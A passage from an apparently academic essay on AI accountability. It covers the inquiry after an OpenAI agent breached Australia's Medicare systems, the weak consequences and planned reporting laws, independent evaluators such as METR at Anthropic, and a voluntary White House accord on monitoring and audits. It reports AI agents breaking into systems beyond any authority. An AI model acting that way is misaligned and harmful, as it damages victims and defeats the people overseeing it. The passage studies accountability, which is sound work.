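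Nobody at OpenAI or Services Australia stopped the agent, and the agent had nothing to lose, as DeBardeleben would point out. The people who could answer for it were at OpenAI. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company's response "was not good enough", that it had delayed because it wanted to establish the facts first, and that it had since learned to give a warning even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) adds that Kwon agreed the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

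The hearing met most of the requirements in Bovens's definition of accountability, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". But it took place only because OpenAI had reported itself. A company that had missed the incident through less careful checks, or had kept quiet about it, would not have had to explain itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

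The consequences were light. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and hadn't begun a criminal investigation.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned, but didn't publish the review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents promptly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The government also wants to consider a new offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by one's AI model. A company that had taken such steps would commit no offence, so there would still be some harms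 for which nobody was guilty.

None of this was law by December. Albanese said reporting would become mandatory, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" it. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, after a series of break-ins by AI agents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to bringing in independent evaluators to examine its work. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

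On 15 October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR is supposed to see the confidential material and publish its conclusions about the risks. Six of its researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

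These terms leave METR freer to publish than it was when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. An evaluator inside the company could also learn things no benchmark measures, such as how long managers knew about a break-in before telling the victim. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop it from releasing a model, but its reports could help hold Anthropic to account by damaging the company's reputation, as long as Anthropic keeps letting METR in.

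OpenAI has done less so far. It signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes the arrangement is a first step towards keeping that promise.

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with four others. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It provides for controls that monitor the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board that reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems. These layers fit DeBardeleben's advice about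 independent checks. But the accord is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though President Trump called it "morally binding".

On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the month. They "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Until auditors publish something, the accord is evidence only of what the companies are willing to promise. It gives Services Australia, or any other victim of an agent, no right to an explanation or compensation.

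### Why the cases can't identify a cause

Inquiries can reconstruct how trust broke down in a particular case by comparing what people said with what they knew at the time, but they can't rerun events with one thing changed. Cruise lost its permits while Waymo kept expanding, but Waymo's cars had a better published record, and Waymo hadn't had a comparable dispute with the regulator over a video. The two companies also had different owners, budgets and luck. Safety and candour are equally convincing explanations for the different outcomes.

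Famous cases are also a skewed sample. Governments tend to set up a Royal Commission when the harm is large and officials seem to have hidden it. They rarely set one up to examine a system that works, or one whose operators quickly admit and correct a small fault. A collection of scandals will therefore contain many systems that were both unreliable and unaccountable, even if the two faults are largely unrelated in general.

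Changes in the law may provide better evidence. When California allowed police to issue notices to the makers of driverless cars in July 2026, someone became responsible for dealing with those notices, but the cars did not immediately become safer. Researchers could compare changes in residents' willingness to ride in California and in a state whose rules stayed the same. They would first have to check that Californians had heard of the new rule.
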